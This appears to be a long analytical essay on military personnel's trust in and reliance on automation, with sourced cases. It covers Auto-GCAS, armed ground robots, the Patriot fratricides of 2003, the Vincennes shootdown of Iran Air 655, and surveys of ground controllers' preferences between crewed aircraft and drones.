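A jet diving at 250 metres a second covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. Those 1.5 seconds also had to allow for errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted pull-up. If the errors could add up to one second, the system could start the pull-up a second early to be safe, and pilots would still accept it. If they could add up to two seconds, the system would either pull up early enough to annoy pilots or fail to prevent some crashes.

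Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid the ground. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent a crash when it is off. Even with these limits, the designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind.

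### What raised and lowered pilots' trust

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation that the US Air Force had cleared for release in 2017, reports that the system initially met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", despite the lives it could save. It also uses the crash of a Black Hawk helicopter, which killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana National Guardsmen, to raise the question of why crews are reluctant to use automation.

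Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California about what had changed their minds. The most important factor was that the system rarely acted when it wasn't needed. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it pulled up the way they had been trained to. The display in front of the pilot also helped, because it shows two arrows that move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system is about to act, so the pull-up doesn't surprise the pilot.

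Researchers on the same project asked people how much automation they would accept in Auto-GCAS, on a scale from 1 to 10. At level 1 the human does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer does it all and tells the human only if it decides to. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the pilots and 80% of the 15 engineers who completed the survey chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

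This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots have only self-based trust, which rests on their own control and skill. However, the pilots had helped to decide when the system would act and could still switch it off, which may be why they accepted losing control for a few seconds. Test pilots are also unusual, since their job is to fly unproven equipment. Some of the researchers worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, which had helped to develop the system, so pilots who disliked it had some reason to soften their criticism.

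Evidence from ordinary squadrons is therefore more useful. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots who flew with the system. In the researchers' judgement, most of these pilots trusted it about as much as it deserved. They began with what the researchers call healthy scepticism, withholding trust until the system had proved trustworthy, and news of lives saved then raised their trust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one such case, in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight and the system rolled the F-16 upright.

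Pilots tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on the system as a whole. This protects trust after a failure and is reasonable if a sensor was broken, but pilots could also come to excuse every fault this way.

In an online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12% had experienced the system taking over their aircraft. The rest must have formed their opinions of it from training, the display, statistics and other pilots' stories. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), which also analysed survey data from 142 F-16 pilots, found that pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use mattered less, and mainly because it made the system seem more useful. A survey can't show which came first, and pilots who use a system may come to see it as useful.

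False alarms are probably the quickest way to lose this trust. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) recall a pilot saying that pilots would probably turn the automation off if it made a single mistake. They also note that people may trust a machine less when they are experts in the task it has taken over, as fighter pilots are in flying.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who expected the system to step in might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows on the display could help them do so by showing how close the ground was. Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. The display can therefore help pilots judge the system correctly, but it can also tempt them to take more risks.

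### Pilots as parents

Pilots have different worries about machines that would fly and fight beside them than about Auto-GCAS, which does one thing. Researchers interviewed 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots about two future systems. The first would prevent collisions between aircraft, and the pilots mainly feared that it would interfere when they needed to fly close to another jet. The second was a robotic wingman that would take orders from a human flight leader. Pilots feared it would add work in an already busy cockpit, and they disliked having no human in the other aircraft to make decisions. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) raises a similar problem for autopilots that would manoeuvre a fighter in combat, since pilots would have to divide their attention between watching the autopilot and doing everything else.

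Lopez, Textor and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about trust and ethics for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*. The pilots described themselves as something like parents and the machine as a child that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, so they might still trust it after it acted unethically. If it did so once they thought it had matured, they would probably lose that trust. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, although they doubted that they could. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or planned to improve.

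This seems to conflict with the pilot's remark that one mistake would be enough, but the pilots may have been imagining different kinds of failure. A false alarm from Auto-GCAS throws the pilot's own jet around, while an unethical act by a robotic wingman would mostly harm someone else. Pilots also have long experience of training junior wingmen, which may have shaped their attitude to robotic ones.

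One weakness of the comparison with a child is that a child grows up gradually in front of its parents, while an air force can replace a drone's software overnight. The new version may be worse at something the old one did well. It is also unclear who would declare the drone mature. If pilots still saw a weapon in service as a learner, they might forgive failures that ought to lower their trust. The 14 pilots were predicting their own reactions, and nobody has checked those predictions against behaviour.

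### Estonian soldiers and unmanned ground vehicles

The best interviews on land forces come from Estonia and concern unmanned ground vehicles, which are robots on wheels or tracks that can carry supplies, sensors or weapons. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) reports on 18 people interviewed for about an hour each between July and September 2021. Fourteen were officers, from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two were non-commissioned officers and two were civilians. Eight had trained to operate the vehicles or served in units that used them. The other ten knew little about robotics or AI.

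People with hands-on experience were more optimistic about the robotic vehicles, and senior officers were especially sceptical. These may be the same finding, since senior officers seldom operate the vehicles themselves. Pekarev studied 18 people, too few to separate the effect of rank from that of experience.

Several of their concerns were specific to fighting on land. Interviewees doubted that a machine could tell fighters from civilians in a town, where fighters may hide among the residents. They also worried about coordinating robots with troops in the same place. For example, if a robot reports a target and the soldiers next to it see nothing, the commander has to decide which to believe. Some thought a headquarters would need extra technicians and lawyers to handle such cases, which would slow it down and make it easier for an enemy to find. Estonia also relies heavily on reservists,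 who have little time to learn a complicated system.

The arguments for robots were that they do not get tired or frightened and might notice something an exhausted soldier would miss. But nearly all the interviewees wanted a human to make the final decision to kill, and held the commander who gave the order responsible for the result. Many would rather have spent the money on conventional equipment.

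Service on land probably did not produce these views. Pekarev also analysed six discussion groups with 53 members of the public, and concluded that the military interviewees did not see unmanned warfare very differently from ordinary citizens. Most of the soldiers, like the citizens, were probably reasoning from general ideas about machines and killing. The interviewers deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined, so one person may have been thinking of a supply cart and another of a robot that chooses its own targets.

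The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* describes ground robots as an increasingly routine way to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in Ukraine, because drones have made these journeys as dangerous as direct combat. An Estonian officer in 2021 could compare a robot with a truck and a driver, but a Ukrainian unit's alternative may be to send someone who is likely to be killed, so even an unreliable robot may be worth depending on.

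### American soldiers with armed robots

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army study of a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers sat inside a modified armoured vehicle and controlled a separate, armed robotic vehicle. Eight soldiers formed four robot crews, each with an operator who drove and a gunner who controlled the weapon. Four others operated the armoured vehicles. All twelve practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the test.

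The four crews each faced seven live-fire engagements and reached the Army's qualifying score in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit its targets, had most of the failures.

Their trust was still low. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it 3.50. For safety, the averages were 1.86 and 3.67. Operators also trusted the cameras and other equipment that showed them their surroundings about half as much as gunners did, at 26 out of 100 against 51. These gaps could easily be due to chance, because there were so few soldiers and their answers varied so widely.

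If the gap is real, the most likely cause is that the operators had to deal with the self-driving function, which had technical faults and was limited to low speeds for safety reasons. Soldiers chose to do many tasks manually, even after substantial training. Their good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the automation worked, and their distrust of it may have been well calibrated. Gunners also rated the autonomous functions low, although they had not used the self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, one crew member's bad experience with a function can lower the trust of another who has not used it.

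A later and much larger Army programme, reported in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six events, including a tabletop war game, a virtual battlefield and mock combat between units. It focused mainly on drones that drop munitions and four-legged robots that carry a gun. Researchers spent a month with the troops at one exercise, where they used questionnaires and also attached cameras and microphones to operators and commanders to record what they said and did.

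The live-fire event was meant to show how trust changes with performance. Eighteen soldiers used the drones in three groups, and each group's system performed at a different level. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it were able to adjust its aim and complete a round of practice. Soldiers who saw these failures would have had good reason to trust the machines less, but Mezzacappa and colleagues have not yet published the trust scores that would show whether they did.

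The researchers also had trouble measuring trust. They thought existing questionnaires, tested mostly on civilians and inexperienced military personnel, missed what matters in battle. So they wrote new questions that asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier they rely on, at tasks such as giving covering fire and not shooting their own side. An analysis of which answers went together found four groups. Three made sense: whether the machine follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. They concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

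### Submariners

Submariners may differ from other service members because they spend long periods cut off from everyone except each other. In a 2018 doctoral symposium paper published by Cranfield University, Field hypothesised that this isolation leads them to place great weight on trust and kinship within the crew, and less on automated teammates such as decision-making software. Field proposed to compare people who serve on land, in the air, on ships and in submarines, but the paper reported no findings. Field's later interviews with British service members found disagreement within each branch.

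Submariners may instead be more used to trusting instruments than people on land, because they spend months in a vessel without windows, relying on machines to supply air, control depth and detect what is in the sea around them. Strong trust between crew members could also either raise or lower their trust in software. For example, a sailor may accept a piece of software because the sonar operator vouches for it. To test these possibilities, researchers could give submariners and surface sailors the same sonar software and compare how often each group follows it, before and after a long deployment.

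### Environment, danger and control

The environment clearly affects what can go wrong. A pilot fears an unwanted pull-up during an attack, and an infantry officer fears a robot that mistakes a resident for a fighter. It is much less clear that the environment determines how much people trust machines in general. Nobody has tested pilots, soldiers and submariners on the same machine. The pilots may have trusted their machine more because it worked better. Auto-GCAS had been in development for about 30 years before pilots in ordinary squadrons used it, while the Fort Carson robots were prototypes.

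Trust also varied within a single environment. The same fighter pilots had different objections to a collision-avoidance system and a robotic wingman, and operators and gunners gave the same robot different scores. The type of platform made no difference to senior officers' trust.

Physical danger alone does not explain the pattern. The Fort Carson operators sat in a separate vehicle from the robot they drove, yet they trusted it least. Most F-16 pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS, even though their lives may depend on it. People seem to compare the risk of using the machine with the risk of doing without it. An unconscious pilot has no other way to survive, so a system that works most of the time is a great improvement.

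The ability to take back control has a clearer effect on reliance than on trust. Soldiers at Fort Carson could drive the robot themselves, and often did. Pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off in advance, but not once they have passed out. Both groups had a say in whether to use the machine. An infantryman walking beside an armed robot that another soldier operates could be harmed by a mistake but can't control the robot or choose whether it is used, much like the Super Hornet crew near the Gettysburg. The published trials cover only operators and crew members.

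## Air-defence crews: how doctrine and training set reliance

Air-defence crews have less freedom than the soldiers at Fort Carson, who could choose to drive their robot by hand. Their service decides how much of the work the computer does, how long they train and who may fire. The US Army has made these choices differently for Patriot than the Navy has for Aegis, a similar system. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues argue from these cases that an organisation can lead its people to rely more or less on a machine. The evidence is good for Patriot but weaker for Aegis.

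### From detection to launch

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington research centre CSIS. When the radar detects an object, the crew or the computer labels it friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. If the battery fires, the missile first flies towards the point where it is predicted to meet the target. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* explains that the control station can correct the missile's course by radio, and that the missile's own radar tracks the target at the end.

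Aegis does much the same from a ship. A comparison by Kahn and colleagues shows that crews can set how much of the work each system does.

| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What is left to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the track | Manual identification | Manual identification | Label it and decide whether to fire |
| Labels the track | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Check the label and decide whether to fire |
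| Picks out the threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Decide whether to fire |
| Fires | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Stop the engagement if it is wrong |

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot system launches a missile only if the crew acts, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew intervenes. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

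"Doctrine" usually means a service's official guidance on how to fight. In Aegis it also means a rule that the crew loads into the computer, such as one that sends an IFF query to every aircraft in a certain area. Crews can switch the identification rules on one at a time, but Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence what the system does.

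### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a threat. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be present. Early studies, some of which Hawley worked on, found that Patriot's rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

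Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, which had little effect. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

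Between 1984 and 2002, the Army went from telling crews to avoid a mode to telling them to start in it. The system had improved, and the Army had good reason to want faster responses to ballistic missiles. But the change in reliance came from headquarters, regardless of what individual operators thought of the system.

Hawley is an excellent source, but he has a stake in the account because the 2003 shootdowns proved him right. He gives no figures for how far training or experience fell, but other reviewers reached similar conclusions. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software, according to Kahn and colleagues. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement.

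### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the jet began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

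The inquiry found several reasons why the label was wrong and nobody corrected it:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected what Iraq actually had.
- The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit.
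- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry also blamed training. The Army had taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had prepared them more for general threats than for false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the jet as its path changed.

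This case fits Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias poorly, though writers often cite it as an example, because the crew had very little evidence against the machine. The missing IFF reply was consistent with the computer's assessment. The crew also followed their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may fire. Under those rules, and with a minute to save their own lives, a crew who doubted Patriot might have fired too. The Army more clearly failed to calibrate crews' trust, because it taught them to trust the system without teaching them when it was likely to be wrong.

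### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it was sent. Its radar picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and it destroyed the jet.

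The director had either forgotten the mode or never known it, so he did not expect the switch, which commanders had added as a human check, to act as the trigger. He could have made this mistake even while doubting the track.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the missile after launch, when the crew had an abort control and, in the board's view, enough evidence to use it. Hawley calls this hindsight, and thinks the crew never knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. In his view they did what their training and commanders had encouraged, and people taught to believe the system could hardly be expected to overrule it within seconds. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

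### What the Army changed

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that in 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked for a study of the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email he described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Changing how much crews trust the system would not solve that problem, because someone who watches a reliable screen all day will be slow to notice the one bad track.

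The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added checks before firing, and began teaching crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which controlled the operations of the Army's Patriot batteries. After the second shootdown, it withdrew the batteries' permission to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in that war. This is the best evidence in the Patriot case that an organisation can set reliance directly, because one order changed what every crew did, whatever they thought of the system. The order could have done harm, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands,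 and the crews were lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center. The crew had also received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend, and knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airport.

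The US investigators had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what the system recorded with what people said. The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles. IFF replies come in several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, which any aircraft may use.

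| Local time | What the tapes recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, Mode III only | Labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | Reported a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight |
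| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, who had permission to fire at this range, waited |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Over 12,000 feet, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had never descended, had stayed within its air corridor and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

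The F-14 report probably came from a quirk of the equipment. The sailor identifying aircraft had selected the airliner as it took off, but his IFF query did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the query stayed pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He attributed the code on his display to the airliner.

Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Most came from a sailor whose console showed the aircraft climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what he already believes. The investigators also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, or called out only ranges that others took for altitudes.

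These reports reached the captain, Will Rogers, through the officer he had chosen to advise him on air threats. That officer could have checked the altitude on his console but did not. He later said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people before and found them reliable.

### Whether the crew rejected correct data

Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which mainly reports an experiment with cadets, goes further and says that the crew rejected the system's output, using the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

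The official record supports only part of this. The altitude and the Mode III code in the system were correct, and the investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had entered the labels "unknown assumed enemy" and later F-14 in the system's record of the track. The adviser trusted his colleagues and never looked at what the system showed, which is closer to overtrust in people than to distrust of a computer.

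The display made this more likely because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. Crowe recommended adding a symbol to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* also reported an earlier fault, which sailors had repaired on 6 June. A check after the shootdown found a dead component in the IFF antenna. The investigators judged its effect insignificant but said it might allow occasional stray readings.

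Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both defended the captain's decision given what he had been told. Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but the investigators rejected the charge. They were US officers examining their own side and did not have the airliner's flight recorder, but the tapes they published were unfavourable to the Navy.

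### Seniority, doctrine and design

Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as biased towards human judgement. Several officers and sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone. On the Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the captain's behalf, could release weapons.

Having senior people in the room helped less than one might expect. Rogers, a captain with years of experience, was in effect relying on the word of one or two petty officers. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of the air-warfare team. The investigators concluded that this removed a second check, and that the sailor reporting the descent took on a leading role partly because he thought that officer was weak. The tapes also show the officer struggling with the console. Another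 sailor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missile, without success, because the officer had not completed his own steps.

The written evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual which warns that IFF may be faulty, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It also tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A sailor who completely distrusts the equipment can therefore follow the manual and still fire at an airliner.

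Orders about the enemy probably mattered more than attitudes to Aegis. The task force had told its ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", an instruction that Crist later moved to correct. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in 1987, commanders also had new rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the battle.

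Yet the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and in the same task force, judged the same aircraft harmless. Two of his crew recalled recognising it as a regular passenger flight. The Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading for it, so its crew had an easier decision. Still, the difference shows that shared orders alone did not determine how each ship judged the aircraft.

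*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation for both the Vincennes and the Patriot cases, tracing such accidents to the way the armed forces buy systems and develop software. Much evidence supports this, including Patriot's overly broad missile criteria and the Aegis query that stayed fixed on the airport after the aircraft had left. Hawley likewise complains that the Pentagon tests systems with users only when it is too late to change the design. But bad design and bad training make each other worse. A well-trained crew might have questioned the missile label, though it would have had less need to if the label had been better.

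### What accident records leave out

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, builds its chapter on human operators around its four sets of cases, all shootdowns of airliners or friendly aircraft. Because accident investigations begin with a failure, such cases can show how reliance goes wrong but not how often it does.

Estimating how often crews make the wrong decision requires knowing how many times they faced a similar one and got it right. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in 2003, of which two hit allied aircraft. The resulting 18% is not the crews' error rate, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft they tracked and did not shoot. The Vincennes inquiry provides rare data on routine encounters. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights.

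States of mind are even harder to recover, because witnesses knew how the event had ended and some faced punishment. One sailor on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet as it approached. The tapes show it passing through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

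## Troops who call in air strikes and the crews who fly drones

A soldier who calls in an air strike near their own position depends on an aircraft that somebody else flies. In 2014 and 2015, two researchers then at George Washington University asked several hundred American troops who do this work whether they wanted a pilot on board, and most did. Drone pilots replied that troops in the same job regularly asked them to fire missiles close to friendly positions. Unlike the Patriot and Aegis cases, which left little evidence of what crews thought beforehand, this case has both stated opinions and records of use, and the two seem to conflict.

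A joint terminal attack controller is a service member certified to direct, from the ground, aircraft attacking near friendly troops, which is known as close air support. A joint fires observer finds targets and passes on information, but cannot direct the attack in a controller's place. The armed drones in the dispute were the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator fly each one from a ground station, which may be on another continent, and speak to the controller as a fighter pilot would.

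### What controllers and observers preferred

*Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) gives the fullest account of the survey's design, although its main subject is whether the Air Force should retire the A-10, a slow, low-flying jet built to support ground troops. Schneider and Macdonald travelled to bases from California to North Carolina and contacted veterans' groups, commanders and social media sites for controllers. Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in situations that differed in whether the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission or civilians were at risk, and they could explain their choices. The article reports about 500 surveys and interviews, while *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) reports about 450 people.

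The pair announced their main results in "Why Troops Don't Trust Drones", published in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, a critique by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), quotes their finding that almost 90% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, a critique by Askonas and Howard (2018), quotes a figure of 63% when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk. Controllers may have been less willing to ask for a crewed aircraft when the crew might be killed, though most still preferred one.

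In interviews, the researchers asked controllers to choose between ten remotely piloted A-10s and one A-10 with a pilot on board, and the controllers chose the single aircraft with the pilot on board. Many said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of a pilot who flew low enough to share their danger and whose main job was to support them.

Respondents also wrote in the names of particular aircraft without being asked. Of more than 100 such answers, 48% named the A-10 and 13% the AC-130, a large gunship that also specialises in ground support. Only 9% named the F-16 and 1% the F-15. A controller who ticked "crewed" may therefore have been picturing an A-10, and might have preferred a Reaper to an F-15. One controller told Schneider and Macdonald, "The guy in the seat is more important than the platform", but he was comparing A-10 pilots with other fighter pilots, who train for many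 missions besides ground support.

### Confidence, trust and preference

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use one for that mission. A controller might be confident that a Reaper could hit a truck and still refuse to use one when friendly soldiers are 50 metres away. Their definition of trust is close to the usual one, except that the survey's scenarios, rather than the definition, supply the consequences of failure. They assumed that enough confidence would eventually produce trust, but could not find the point at which this happens.

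The survey was not a very good measure of trust in the sense of willingness to use drones, because it asked people to choose between two options. Someone who prefers the train to the bus will usually still be willing to take the bus. The researchers could have asked whether, if no other aircraft could arrive for 20 minutes, a controller would rather have a drone or no air support. The results support the claim that troops preferred crewed aircraft, but not the stronger claim that they don't trust drones.

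Troops may also have had a practical reason, rather than a prejudice against drones, for preferring a pilot on board. Foreign Affairs' *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply to the original article, accepts that drone pilots had a "soda straw" view. Their cameras showed a small area in fine detail but little of what surrounded it, which matters when friendly and enemy troops are close together. The question about ten remote A-10s kept the type of aircraft the same, but the remote pilots might still have seen less than pilots on board. The reply disagrees with the original article about the remedy. The original article argued that "building better drones will not solve this problem", but engineers can work on widening the view.

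### Whether experience made a difference

Askonas and Howard explained the results more simply, saying that most respondents barely knew drones. Howard had been a controller with US Marine reconnaissance troops in Iraq and had directed both kinds of aircraft. The two argue that there were too few armed drones before about 2010 for most controllers outside special operations to have worked with them. Marine controllers also seldom trained with them, because the Marines had none of their own.

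Macdonald and Schneider replied with four comparisons from their data.

| Experience | Result |
|---|---|
| Service in Iraq or Afghanistan | No significant link with preference |
| Having directed an armed drone in combat | No significant difference |
| An above-average share of missions directed with drones (the average was 20%) | Slightly more preference for drones, p = .308 |
| Above-average contact with drone crews, in person or by phone | Twice as many preferred drones, and twice as many had no preference, p = .1146 |

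The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if experience had no effect. It is about 31% for drone missions and about 11% for contact. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, so neither difference is significant.

The researchers' test was too weak to rule out an effect of experience that a commander would care about. When the enemy was close, few respondents chose drones, so even a large relative change would involve few people. Suppose that 300 controllers had little contact with drone crews and 10% of them preferred drones, while another 150 had more contact. A survey of this size would have about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if about 20% of the second group preferred drones. The researchers did find a doubling, but it was not statistically significant.

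The result counts against a very large effect of experience. If most controllers who had worked with drones had come to prefer them, a sample of 450 would almost certainly have shown it. The average of 20% also weakens the argument that unfamiliarity explains the controllers' views, though many of them may still have had no experience at all.

A controller could count as having "above-average contact" after meeting one drone crew in ten, because contact was rare overall. Controllers had met the crew in person beforehand 12% of the time for crewed aircraft and 6% for drones, and had spoken by phone 30% and 13% of the time, respectively. If closer contact does build trust, these data probably understate the effect. They also cannot show whether contact or trust came first, since units that already liked drones may have made more effort to meet the crews.

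The Air Force had some hope that contact between controllers and drone crews would help. In *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives*, Barclay quotes a controller who valued training in Nevada because controllers could see the aircraft up close and meet crews they might later work with. The controller also said that having drones overhead made troops feel safer. Barclay wrote the article in 2016 for the public affairs office of the wing that flies the drones, so it is weak evidence of what controllers in general thought.

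### Who answered the survey

Anderson and colleagues were nine officers and researchers, including senior pilots of the Predator, Reaper and Gray Eagle (the Army's version of the Predator). They had a professional interest in the answer, but they also had about ten thousand hours of flight experience between them.

Anderson and colleagues' first objection to the sample is that it includes observers, who have no authority to direct a strike. They compare this to asking unlicensed cyclists about motorcycle helmets. The objection is sound if the question is which aircraft people choose in combat. It is weaker if the question is whom troops trust with their lives, because an observer near the target has as much to lose as the controller. Reporting the two groups separately would have addressed both questions.

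The survey also did not record who belonged to special operations units, whose controllers had the most experience with drones. Macdonald and Schneider left the question out for security reasons and used the share of missions with drones as a substitute. Anderson and colleagues thought ordinary anonymity would have been enough protection. The substitute is reasonable but crude, because it puts a special operations controller who had used drones on 40% of his missions, with crews he knew, in the same group as a regular soldier who had used them on two missions out of five.

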